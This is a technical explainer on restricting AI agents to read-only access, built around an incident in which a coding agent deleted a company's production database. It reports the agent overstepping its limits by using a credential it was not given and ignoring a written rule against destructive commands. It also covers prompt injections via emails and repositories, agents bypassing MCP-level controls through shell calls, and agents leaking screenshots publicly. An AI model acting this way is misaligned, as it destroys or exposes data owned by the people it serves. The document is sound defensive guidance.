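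More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The next day, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes. They were counting from when Cooper and Crane got in touch, so PocketOS was without its recent data for far longer.

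When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. If this one is accurate, the agent misjudged how far its action reached and used a credential nobody had given it for the task, which are two of the causes Anthropic lists. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions.

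This account shows all four conditions: the agent could read a powerful token, it could run a program that sends web requests, the network let the request out, and Railway accepted the token from a client it had never seen. Crane reports no prompt injection or outside interference, so the case is direct evidence about agents that overstep, and only suggests what a compromised agent could do.

The incident also didn't test a read-only command list. Crane describes written rules and the safety features that Cursor advertises. One is Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan, but Crane doesn't say the agent was using it. The case therefore shows what an agent can do with a raw API call and a token that can write, but it doesn't show an agent bypassing a working filter.

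Most of the detail about the agent's steps comes from Crane alone, but Railway confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API handled the request like one from a deployment script.

### Did narrower tokens exist?

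Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full administrative power. Abdelwahab says the token had access to the whole account but that "the right scope existed".

Railway is right about environments and resources. A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project, as well as tokens limited to one team. PocketOS could have had a token that worked only in staging.

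Crane is right about operations. Railway's current documentation still lists only account, workspace and project tokens for direct use of the API. These differ in which resources they can reach, but none of them allows only reads or only changes to domains.

Suppose the 20 writes in the earlier example exist in both staging and production, and two of them manage domains. Railway's documentation lists no operations that a project token can't perform within its own environment, so the table is based on the assumption that the token can perform all 20 there.

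| Token | Writes in staging | Writes in production | Available from Railway in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Project token for staging | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Project token for production | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Token for domains only | 2 | 2 | No |
| Read-only API token | 0 | 0 | No |

A staging token would have saved the production database, but PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, and the domains a company's customers use normally point to production. If that was the case here, the narrowest suitable token was a project token for production, and an agent that found it could still have deleted the production volume. So Abdelwahab's statement is true of the choices Railway offered, but the "right scope" may not have prevented the deletion.

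Railway checks some operations when an outside app uses an OAuth token to act on a user's behalf. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin permissions for these apps. In brezzy1337's support thread, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee explains that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service, whereas personal API tokens bypass that check.

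Both sides agree that the token creation process was part of the problem. Crane says it gave no warning that a token for routine domain work could delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that it didn't make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. Railway has promised to revisit the process.

They also describe the backups differently. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that the backups had gone with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion also covered the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps offsite copies for disasters. The recovery shows that the data still existed somewhere, but Crane needed Railway's help to reach it and had no usable backups for more than a day.

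### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announces that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

An earlier loss had exposed the same gap. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the API while trying to repair a database, and lost production data. This happened on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, and a person with a script can make this mistake just as easily. The reply is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's later statement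 that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer.

The delay doesn't make W smaller. An agent with the same token can still order the deletion, but the owner has two days to reverse it. This works well for an accident that somebody notices. It offers less protection against a compromised agent, which could use the token's other writes, such as changing a service's settings or deploying different code. Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email. He also suggests a prompt to type the volume's name, but an agent can do that by itself.

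Railway's *Backups* page still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer who wants a backup to survive a compromised agent should keep it with another provider or in another account, under a credential the agent cannot obtain.

Railway also recommends its remote MCP server to people who use agents. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token needs to be stored in a file. The server has a fixed set of tools, but they limit only what the agent does through the server, so Abdelwahab's claim that they mean "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API. An agent with a shell can do the same even after its owner installs the MCP server, if an old account token is still on the disk.

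The server's tokens are also short-lived, which limits how long a thief can use one but does little to prevent a quick deletion. Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Customers have continued to ask for a read-only token. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, from about August 2026, dimau wanted one to keep an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. It suggested the MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which PocketOS had already given its agent.

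An operator may be able to limit the token by creating it from a separate user account for the agent, with only the Viewer role in one project. An account token can do only what its user can do, and Railway's Viewer role lets project members read but not deploy or see environment variables. Before relying on this, the operator should check that Railway refuses a harmless test write made with the token.

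## What does a token without write permission guarantee?

If an agent with a read-only token ignores its command list and calls the API from its own script, the service will still refuse to change anything. The service refuses regardless of the client because it decides based on the token and the requested operation, which every request must include. AWS states in its IAM documentation that a policy applies "regardless of the method that you use to perform the operation", so a request from the web console gets the same answer as one from a script. In a blog post on agents, AWS gives the example of `s3:DeleteObject`, the permission to delete a file from its S3 storage service. An agent whose role lacks that permission can't delete files through an MCP server or a shell.

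### Two assumptions

The guarantee depends on the service checking permissions correctly. A service might not check an operation, or might treat an operation as a read when it changes something. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for limiting what agents can do on services such as Gmail, and the system's guarantee covers only services that behave as specified. For example, a tool that is supposed to read an email has to read it and not delete it.

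An operator usually can't inspect these checks, so they have to trust the provider or test a sample of writes. But the provider knows what its own operations do, while someone writing a command list often has to work that out from documentation.

The guarantee also holds only if the agent can't get a stronger credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's *effective authority* as everything it can cause a system to do, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. The service can supply a stronger credential, because some reads return secrets. For example, one of Qovery's GET addresses returns a database's master password.

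### OAuth scopes

When a user connects an assistant to a Google account, OAuth limits the assistant's token in four steps:

1. The assistant sends the user to Google's login page and names the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in and consents.
3. Google issues a temporary access token tied to those scopes.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and Google refuses any operation that none of the scopes covers.

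If the token's scopes cover only reads, Google refuses writes even from a compromised assistant. But the assistant's developer chooses which scopes to request, and may ask for more than the tools need. Zhu and colleagues studied the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, comparing the scopes each connector requested with the smallest set that would support its tools. They found six connectors with excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 API methods when 32 would have been enough, and its Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 methods when 5 would have been enough.

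ChatGPT's interface advertised these two connectors as read-only, although their tokens allowed changing and deleting emails and calendar events. Users who relied on that description were protected from writes only by the application, not by the token, and didn't know it. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested no extra permissions, but its Google Drive connector had an optional scope for modifying and deleting files. These findings date from December 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since. Users can check the current scopes on the consent page, which is better evidence than the connector's description.

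### A read-only database user

A database can refuse writes from user accounts that have only read permission. MongoDB publishes an MCP server with a `--readOnly` option, which leaves the agent only the tools for reading data, connecting and fetching metadata. The option is off by default. MongoDB recommends turning it on and also giving the server its own database user with the `read` role. It tells customers never to give the server credentials that allow writes.

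If an agent with a shell takes the server's password and connects through an ordinary database program, the `--readOnly` option has no effect. The database still refuses the agent's writes because the agent has logged in as the read-only user.

MongoDB's server may hold a second credential, for the API of Atlas, MongoDB's cloud service. This API manages the databases and the accounts that can log in to them. MongoDB recommends the Project Read Only role for an agent that only needs to view this information. If an operator instead chose Project Database Access Admin, the role for managing database users, a compromised agent with access to that credential could create a database user with write permission and log in as that user.

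### Narrowing an AWS role for one tool call

The simplest read-only setup on AWS is an IAM role that permits only reads. An agent with many tools might need many such roles, so AWS suggests keeping one broader role and narrowing it whenever a tool needs access.

A program takes on a role by calling `AssumeRole`, an operation that returns temporary credentials. The caller can include a *session policy*, which limits what those credentials permit. If R is the set of operations that the role's own policy permits and S is the set that the session policy permits, then the temporary credentials permit

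**A(session) = R ∩ S.**

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that can list, read, write and delete files in one storage bucket, `productionapp`. Suppose an agent calls a tool that only needs to read a file from this bucket:

1. A trusted process receives the tool call and recognises the tool as one that only reads.
2. The process calls `AssumeRole` for the broad role. It passes `ReadOnlyAccess`, a ready-made AWS policy, as the session policy and sets a lifetime of one hour.
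3. AWS returns temporary credentials for the narrowed session.
4. The process gives only these credentials to the tool, which requests the file.
5. IAM checks the request against both policies and allows it. If the tool tried to delete the file, IAM would refuse.

| Operation | Role | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files in `productionapp` | permits | permits | allowed |
| Read a file in `productionapp` | permits | permits | allowed |
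| Write a file in `productionapp` | permits | does not permit | refused |
| Delete a file in `productionapp` | permits | does not permit | refused |
| Read a file in another bucket | does not permit | permits | refused |

The last row shows that a session policy can't add permissions. `ReadOnlyAccess` covers reads well beyond this bucket, but the role doesn't.

The agent must not be the process that calls `AssumeRole`, because the session policy is an optional parameter. A caller who leaves it out gets everything the role permits, and a compromised agent would leave it out. In AWS's blog post, the agent makes this call itself, which is safe only if "agent" means the fixed program around the model and the model cannot make the call on its own. On AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, the program makes the call with an execution role that applies to everything the agent does there. If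 one of the agent's tools runs arbitrary code, that code may be able to use the execution role too.

The narrowed session must also lack permission to assume broader roles. When a caller assumes a role, AWS ignores the caller's previous permissions, so the first session's limits would not apply to the second. The narrowed credentials also keep working after the tool call until they expire, so an agent that can read them could use them for other reads for up to an hour.

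### Exceptions and ceilings in AWS

The intersection rule has an exception. AWS customers can attach a policy to a resource, such as a bucket, as well as to a role. A session policy limits write permission that the bucket's policy grants to the role, but not write permission that it grants to an individual session by name, because AWS adds that permission after creating the session. An operator who relies on a session policy therefore needs to check the resource policies for grants to named sessions.

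A resource policy can also protect the bucket. AWS gives an example that explicitly denies deletion to everyone, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. The agent then can't delete files even if somebody gives it too broad a role, as long as it can't edit the bucket's policy. But nobody else can delete files either until an administrator changes the policy.

People who use a ready-made assistant such as Claude Code usually can't add session policies to its calls. They can instead name a narrow role in the MCP server's configuration, but each developer has to choose the right one, and AWS reports that developers often use their own administrator credentials.

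A security team can limit the damage from a poor choice with a *permission boundary*, a policy that grants nothing itself but limits what a role's own policy can grant. If the boundary permits the set B, the session's permissions are R ∩ B ∩ S, with the same exception for resource policies that name the session. A boundary works best on roles that only agents use, because a boundary on a developer's role restricts the developer too. *Service control policies* set a similar maximum for every role in an AWS account.

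### Qovery's API Policy Token

A role can restrict an agent only as finely as the provider's permissions allow. *Full Control Over Permissions, Welcome API Policy Tokens* (Carrano, 2026) gives an example from Qovery. A team wants an agent to investigate failed deployments in its test environment, then redeploy or roll back. But the narrowest Qovery role that permits these actions also permits deleting the environment.

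Qovery's API Policy Token, announced in August 2026, has a policy instead of a role. The customer writes the policy in Rego, the language of the open-source program Open Policy Agent, and Qovery checks every request made with the token against it. The policy's rules can depend on the action, the resource, the HTTP method and the contents of the request. The team in Carrano's example can use this to allow the two actions in that one environment and refuse everything else.

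Qovery's sample read-only policy refuses all requests except GET and HEAD requests for one environment. (A HEAD request retrieves information about a response without its contents.) Claude Code's command patterns couldn't express such a rule, but Qovery's service can apply it easily because the method is explicit in the finished request.

The token authenticates as an administrator of the whole organisation, so only the policy limits what it can do. Qovery's *Create an organization policy api token* warns that a policy which allows everything grants full administrative access. An error in the policy is therefore more serious than the same error in an AWS session policy. If an AWS customer writes a session policy that permits too much, the role still limits the session to R. With a policy token, R contains everything an administrator can do, so R ∩ S equals S.

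Only an owner or administrator can create a policy token. Whoever writes the policy can reduce the risk by keeping the default refusal and adding one permission at a time. Changes take effect immediately, so each edit is worth testing by trying a forbidden operation on a disposable environment. Qovery still labels the feature a preview.

### Services without a suitable token

The main objection to relying on the service's check is that the service may not offer a suitable token. Prilik ran into the simplest form of this problem with Lunch Money, where every access token allowed all reads and writes.

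Lunch Money has since fixed part of this. Under its *API Terms of Use*, last modified on 6 November 2026, a personal access token still has no scopes and works with every documented operation. But the company now also issues tokens to OAuth applications, with scopes such as read, create, update and delete, and requires a review only before an application serves other people. So a user can apparently register an application for their own account, request only the read scope and connect an agent through it, though this takes more work than copying a personal token.

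Other services have offered narrower tokens throughout their APIs. The *API permissions reference* from Stripe, a payments company, lists the permissions available for its customers' restricted keys. Every API operation belongs to at least one permission, and reading an account notice requires a different permission from changing it. A customer can therefore create a read-only key by selecting only the read permissions.

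Even where a suitable token exists, people may choose a broader one because the agent's next task will need it. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If its token has GitHub's broad `repo` scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and can apply them to any repository open to the user. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. An attacker has reportedly used text in a public repository to make an agent with such excess access read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. A read-only token for the one repository would have prevented that. But if the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it needs write access, and the task after that may involve another repository.

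Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a small set of permanent permissions and granting it more for limited periods. Each temporary grant would use part of a budget, and the agent would see how much while planning. They present this as a research agenda and haven't tested it.

Scopes can also be too coarse when an agent has to write. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope covers a whole type of operation, even when a task needs only one operation on one object. For example, if a user asks an agent to send one email to a colleague, the scope for sending email lets the agent send any message to anyone.

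### How MiniScope chooses scopes

A service sometimes offers several sets of scopes that would each suffice for a task. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 API methods can be authorised by any of several scopes. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to choose among these sets automatically.

The agent first submits a plan listing the API calls it wants to make. For each call, MiniScope looks up the scopes that would permit it. It then solves an optimisation problem:

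**Minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan.**

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of API methods it permits, so the system tends to choose scopes that permit little beyond what the plan needs.

In an invented example, an agent needs to list a company's events and its meeting rooms. An events scope permits 3 methods and a rooms scope permits 4 others, all of them read-only. A third scope, for planning, permits 5 methods, including both calls the agent needs, but one of the 5 deletes bookings.

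| Choice | Methods permitted | Writes permitted | MiniScope's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and rooms | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Planning | 5 | 1 | 5 |

MiniScope would choose the planning scope because it permits fewer methods, even though it lets the agent delete. An operator who wants read-only access needs a different scoring rule. If each write counted as 100 and each read as 1, the planning scope would total 104, and MiniScope would choose the other two scopes because their combined total is lower. Zhu and colleagues' method works with any scoring rule, so the operator could make this change.

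The number of methods a scope permits can also be a poor measure of how much data an agent can reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events permits more methods than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope places the public scope higher in its hierarchy, even though it covers only public events.

After choosing permissions, MiniScope asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the agent first requests read-only access to find it. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then has to ask for a broader permission, which gives the user a chance to notice and refuse. If the user has already granted a scope that covers deletion, however, MiniScope doesn't ask again.

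MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent a session token that works only through MiniScope. This prevents a malicious agent from submitting a harmless plan, receiving the credentials and then using them for something else. But MiniScope forwards approved calls with the real credentials, which may permit more than the chosen scopes. If they do, only MiniScope, not the service, enforces the read-only limit.

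### When there is no smallest choice

In the planning example, each choice permits something that the other doesn't, so neither is the smallest if the only test is whether one set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how often this happens with the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish.

Xu downloaded the published descriptions of 517 Google APIs, which cover 23,852 methods. Each description lists the scopes that authorise each method, and a token needs only one of them to call it. Google lists more than one scope for 46% of the methods.

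The study treats a task as a set of methods T and a grant as a set of scopes F. Those scopes permit a set of methods A(F), and the grant is sufficient when T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal when no other sufficient grant permits a proper subset of A(F). Xu generated tasks from the structure of the APIs, for example by taking all the methods for one kind of resource, and used a program to find every minimal grant for each task. A task has no single least-privileged choice if it has two or more minimal grants that permit different sets of methods.

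| Tasks | Number | No single least-privileged choice |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all methods for one kind of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |
| Microsoft Graph, three authorisation modes | 967 | 29.8–33.3% |

Microsoft Graph is the API for services such as Outlook and Teams. Its highest figure comes from only 24 tasks, but the other two modes, with at least 450 tasks each, give nearly the same result.

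Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, has two minimal grants:

| Scope | Methods permitted | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

An operator worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery`, which reaches fewer services, while one worried about changes would prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`. Despite its name, `cloud-platform.read-only` permits 61 methods that Xu counts as changing something. Some of these may only read data, because Xu classified methods mainly by HTTP method and excluded only recognisable exceptions. An operator who needs a firm guarantee should check which methods the scope permits, and can also give the account only view-only IAM roles.

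These results weaken the objection considerably for Google, where about 97% of the resource tasks have a single least-privileged choice, but it remains serious for Microsoft Graph. The study measures only whether there is one smallest grant, and that grant may still be broad. If a service had only one scope and it permitted everything, every task would have a single least-privileged choice, but no agent could have read-only access. Xu also generated the tasks behind these percentages, and agents' real tasks may be distributed differently.

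Models don't always choose the narrowest grant, even when told to. Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants for 285 Microsoft Graph tasks and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one permitting the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1%, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, writes and services reached, and whether the grant included administrative functions. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. For a read-only agent, that person can rank them first by the number of writes they permit.

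### Supplying a missing distinction

When a service has no read-only token, an operator may still be able to give the agent a separate account that can only view data, such as one with Railway's Viewer role. This works only if the service lets a second account see the same data with a role that has fewer permissions. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends a managed identity for each agent, with only the roles it needs.

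With a policy token, the customer can make distinctions that the provider's roles don't, but is then responsible for the policy. Few services offer policy tokens, and the customer can't add them to a service that doesn't.

A third option is an intermediary that holds a broader credential. Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* describes a *token broker* that exchanges its own token for a narrower one and gives only that to the program that needs it. For example, the narrower token might allow reading only the files in one bucket whose names begin with "customer-a". Google's storage service still makes the final check, so the agent cannot write with the narrower token. Google offers this exchange only for Cloud Storage and suggests separate service accounts with different roles for its other services.

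If the service can't issue a narrower token, the intermediary has to keep the full token and check each request itself, as Prilik's MCP server does for Lunch Money. It then has to run where the agent can't get the token by reading the intermediary's files or memory.

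## Do service rules that recognise agent traffic close the gap?

AWS and Google Cloud both let a customer restrict an agent more tightly than the person whose login it uses. The provider enforces these rules itself, as with credential-layer scoping, but only on requests that arrive through its own MCP servers. An agent can bypass them by sending a raw API call with the same login. To close the gap, the operator still has to block the agent's raw API calls or remove the write permission they rely on.

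### How AWS marks a request

The AWS MCP Server, the most general of several managed MCP servers that AWS hosts, left preview on 6 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). According to AWS, one of the server's tools can run any of more than 15,000 API operations with the developer's existing credentials. Customers can't change the server's code to add a session policy, so its calls carry the developer's full permissions.

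To let customers restrict the agent anyway, AWS marks the requests. When a managed server forwards a request to another AWS service, it adds two *context keys*, which are facts about a request that an IAM policy can test:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any managed MCP server.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the particular server.

The receiving service then checks the request against the customer's ordinary IAM policies, which can refer to these keys.

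A caller can't forge the keys because AWS adds them inside its own systems, after the request has left the customer's machine. Other facts about a request are easier to fake. For example, `aws:UserAgent` identifies the client program, but the caller writes the header that supplies its value. AWS therefore warns customers not to use it to keep out unauthorised callers.

Protecting the key against forgery matters most for a rule that grants something to MCP traffic. It adds little to a rule that refuses MCP traffic, because an agent avoids the refusal when the key is absent and so has no reason to forge it.

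### One deletion by two routes

AWS publishes a policy statement that denies `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket` when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Suppose a developer's role permits both operations but also includes this statement. An agent using the developer's credentials mistakes a production file for a temporary one and tries to delete it.

| Step | Through the managed server | From the agent's shell |
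|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks for the deletion through the server's general tool | The agent runs AWS's command-line program with a delete command |
| 2 | A proxy program on the developer's machine sends the request to the managed server, using the developer's credentials | The command-line program sends the request to S3, using the same credentials |
| 3 | The managed server forwards the request to S3 and adds the key | Nothing adds the key |
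| 4 | The role permits the deletion, but the denial matches and overrides it | The role permits the deletion, and the denial doesn't match |
| Result | S3 refuses | S3 deletes the file |

AWS describes the same outcome in its security guidance, saying that the agent has "two paths to the same AWS API" and that the rule governs only one. A script that calls AWS directly gets the same result as the shell command. So does a request through the older AWS API MCP Server, which customers run themselves and which doesn't add the keys.

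In terms of the earlier formula, let D be the changes that the rule denies. Through the managed server, the agent can make the changes that its credential permits except those in D, written A(c) ∖ D. Through the shell it can make all of A(c), so

**W = (A(c) ∖ D) ∪ A(c) = A(c).**

The rule hasn't reduced W. If the agent had no direct path, W would be A(c) ∖ D, but access still wouldn't be read-only under the published rule, because D contains only two operations. If the role permits it, the agent can still use the managed server to replace the file with a new upload or delete a database table. To make that path read-only, an operator has to deny every write.

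For the direct path, AWS recommends narrowing the role, which limits the agent by either route. It also recommends removing shells and other general-purpose execution tools from agents that need only MCP servers. AWS says that tool restriction and IAM controls together close the gap, which is right if no other direct path remains.

### Refusing direct requests instead

An operator might try to reverse the rule, so that AWS accepts requests only through a managed server. AWS publishes such a policy for EKS, its service for running Kubernetes. The policy allows EKS operations if the value of `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is the EKS server. A direct request lacks this key, so this statement grants it nothing. Callers must not be able to forge the key, because adding it to a direct request would give them access.

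Direct requests are still allowed, however, if another policy on the same role permits EKS operations without that condition. To block them, the operator needs a deny statement that covers direct requests. AWS's reference guide describes `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` as false on direct requests, but also lists it as present only on requests from an MCP server. A careful operator would therefore use `BoolIfExists`, which also matches when the key is missing.

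But this denial would also stop the developer from working directly. The operator wants the developer, but not the agent, to be able to delete a file from a terminal, even when both use the same program, machine and credentials. S3 can receive identical requests from the two, and a rule can't distinguish them. If the operator refuses all direct requests and also denies writes through the managed server, the whole role becomes read-only, which is easier to achieve by removing its write permissions.

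### Tags that stay with the credential

For MCP servers that customers run themselves, AWS suggests *session tags*. When the server calls `AssumeRole`, it attaches a label to the temporary credentials, such as `AccessType` with the value `AI`. An IAM policy can then deny deletions to any session with that label. In the same call, the server can also pass a session policy, which restricts the session directly instead of only labelling it.

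A session tag covers more paths than the managed MCP server's keys do. AWS's reference guide lists the tag as a property of the principal, the identity making the request, and the server's keys as properties of the request. AWS attaches the tag to the temporary credentials when it issues them, so if an agent copies those credentials and uses them from a shell, the tag still applies and AWS still refuses the deletion. The server's keys are present only on requests that the server forwards, so a request that bypasses the server doesn't have them.

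In the table below, the underlying role always permits deletion. One policy denies it when the MCP key is true, and the other denies it when the session has the `AI` tag.

| Request to delete | Denial based on the MCP key | Denial based on the session tag |
|---|---|---|
| Managed server, developer's credentials | refused | allowed |
| Self-managed server, tagged credentials | allowed | refused |
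| Shell, tagged credentials | allowed | refused |
| Shell, developer's credentials | allowed | allowed |

The last row shows the remaining weakness. A self-managed server needs another credential to call `AssumeRole`, and on a developer's machine this may be the developer's own login. If the agent can use that login, it can call AWS without the tag.

The tag also depends on the server's code, because the program that calls `AssumeRole` sets the tags. AWS therefore tells customers they must trust that nobody has modified the server. An operator can reduce this dependence by having the role refuse any `AssumeRole` request that lacks the tag, or by permanently attaching the tag to a role that only agents use. Both options work regardless of the server's code, but neither helps if the agent can still obtain an untagged credential with write permission.

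### Google Cloud's read-only rule

Google Cloud checks two permissions when an agent calls a tool on one of its MCP servers. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, the caller needs both `mcp.tools.call`, the permission to call MCP tools, and the permission that the underlying service requires. For example, to read the description of a BigQuery dataset, the caller also needs `bigquery.datasets.get`.

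A customer can make the first check depend on the tool. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a rule that denies `mcp.tools.call` to everyone when the attribute `tool.isReadOnly` is false. The rule treats a missing value as false, so Google also refuses calls to unlabelled tools.

The attribute comes from the tool's annotation, and the rule doesn't examine what a particular call would do. For example, BigQuery's `execute_sql` tool can run any query, including one that deletes a table, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. Google doesn't annotate it as read-only, so the rule blocks even a harmless query sent through it. BigQuery's other query tool, `execute_sql_readonly`, accepts only SELECT statements, which fetch data. Google annotates it as read-only, so the rule allows calls to it.

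These annotations deserve more trust than an unknown server's, because the rule covers only Google's own servers, and Google labels the tools on them. They still depend on Google's judgement, which was cautious for `execute_sql`. In an earlier version of Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, that tool also accepted only SELECT statements, but Google annotated it as not read-only, presumably because a query could have side effects by calling a function outside the database.

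Google later gave the same tool the power to change and delete data. If a customer had allowed `execute_sql` by name, agents whose roles permitted those changes would have gained that power without the customer editing anything. The read-only rule would have refused the tool before and after the change. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends the rule partly because a trusted server can add new tools without notice. If Google labels a new tool correctly, the customer doesn't have to update a list.

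The rule has one documented exception. Customers can't use these attributes to control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organises their projects and folders.

### What governs a direct request to Google

A direct request to BigQuery's API doesn't call an MCP tool, so it doesn't need the `mcp.tools.call` permission. According to Google Cloud, IAM checks the policy on a resource whenever an authenticated caller tries to access it. To delete a table, the caller needs BigQuery's own permission to delete tables.

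The read-only attribute has no effect on this check. Google enforces the attribute only for `mcp.tools.call`, and a customer can't combine it with any other permission in a deny rule. So an agent with a shell can delete the table directly if the identity it uses has a role that allows deletion.

A customer can instead deny the underlying permission. According to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, a denial applies regardless of the caller's roles. Denying BigQuery's permission to delete tables would therefore stop the deletion by either route, but it would also stop a person who shares the agent's identity.

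AWS used to have a similar arrangement, with separate permissions for calling its MCP server's read-only and read-write tools. It has stopped using them and warns that old denials based on these permissions "no longer have any effect". A customer who relied on such a denial to keep agents from writing needs to replace it with a rule based on the context keys.

### Different limits for people and agents

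Despite the gap, these rules let a person and an agent share one role with different limits. A permission boundary can't do this, because it restricts everyone who uses the role. Under AWS's rule, a developer can delete a file from a terminal, while an agent that tries to delete it through the managed server gets an error. The rule should prevent many honest mistakes if the agent normally works through the managed server.

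An organisation can also apply the rule more widely. AWS provides a service control policy that organisations can use to turn off its managed MCP servers by blocking every action requested through them. Google lets a customer block MCP calls from every application except one, identified by its OAuth client ID.

AWS's context keys identify requests that come through a managed MCP server, for which `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. AWS presents the keys as a way to distinguish "AI-driven" actions from "human-initiated" ones, but a request without that key may have come from either a person or an agent's shell.

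### An audit trail

The same limitation affects the logs. CloudTrail, AWS's record of API calls, stores the developer's role and session, along with the managed server's name in the `invokedBy` field. An investigator can search for that name to find what agents did through the server. But AWS classes these calls as *data events*, which CloudTrail records only if the customer has turned on logging for them.

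When an agent deletes a file from its shell, the log shows the developer's role and no MCP server, just as it would if the developer had typed the command. Searching the log for the MCP server and finding nothing therefore doesn't rule out the agent, so the investigator also needs the harness's record of the commands the agent ran. For calls made through the managed server, the log's `userAgent` and `invokedBy` fields both name the server, but `invokedBy` is better evidence because a direct caller can choose its own user agent.

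Session tags let an investigator follow the agent further. CloudTrail records the tags when a server calls `AssumeRole`, and the session name links that event to later requests. This should work even if the agent uses the temporary credentials from its shell.

Google Cloud logs MCP calls under a separate service name, such as `bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp`. Logs of data access through MCP are off by default because they can be large, according to Google Cloud, so a customer who wants a full record has to enable them. BigQuery also adds the label `goog-mcp-server: true` to queries that come through its MCP query tools.

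Giving each agent its own identity makes the limits and the logs more reliable. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends a dedicated service account with only the necessary roles, calling this the "first and most critical layer of defense". The service can then apply the agent's limits and record its name whichever path the agent takes, as long as the agent can't also use the developer's login.

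## What harm can an agent do with read permission alone?

Even if a service refuses all of an agent's writes, the agent may copy customer records from that service to a public web page hosted elsewhere. Security engineers distinguish *integrity*, which means that nobody changes data without permission, from *confidentiality*, which means that nobody learns it without permission. Read-only commands and read-only tokens protect integrity, but even when they work perfectly, they don't control where data goes after the agent has read it.

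To leak data, an agent has to read it and then send it to someone who shouldn't have it. It may send the data by writing to another service, such as in an email or a comment, or by making a request that looks like a read. A web address can contain data, so when an agent fetches a page from an attacker's server, the attacker can see whatever the agent put in the address. For this reason, Qovery has the harness ask a person before it runs `curl` or `wget`.

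### Leaks without an attacker

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that disclosed company data while trying to finish ordinary work. Developers had asked them to show that a user interface change worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some put their screenshots in public repositories.

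The security company Glow Labs found more than 13,000 such images from over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer, an agent checked a fix to an internal billing screen, then created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there.

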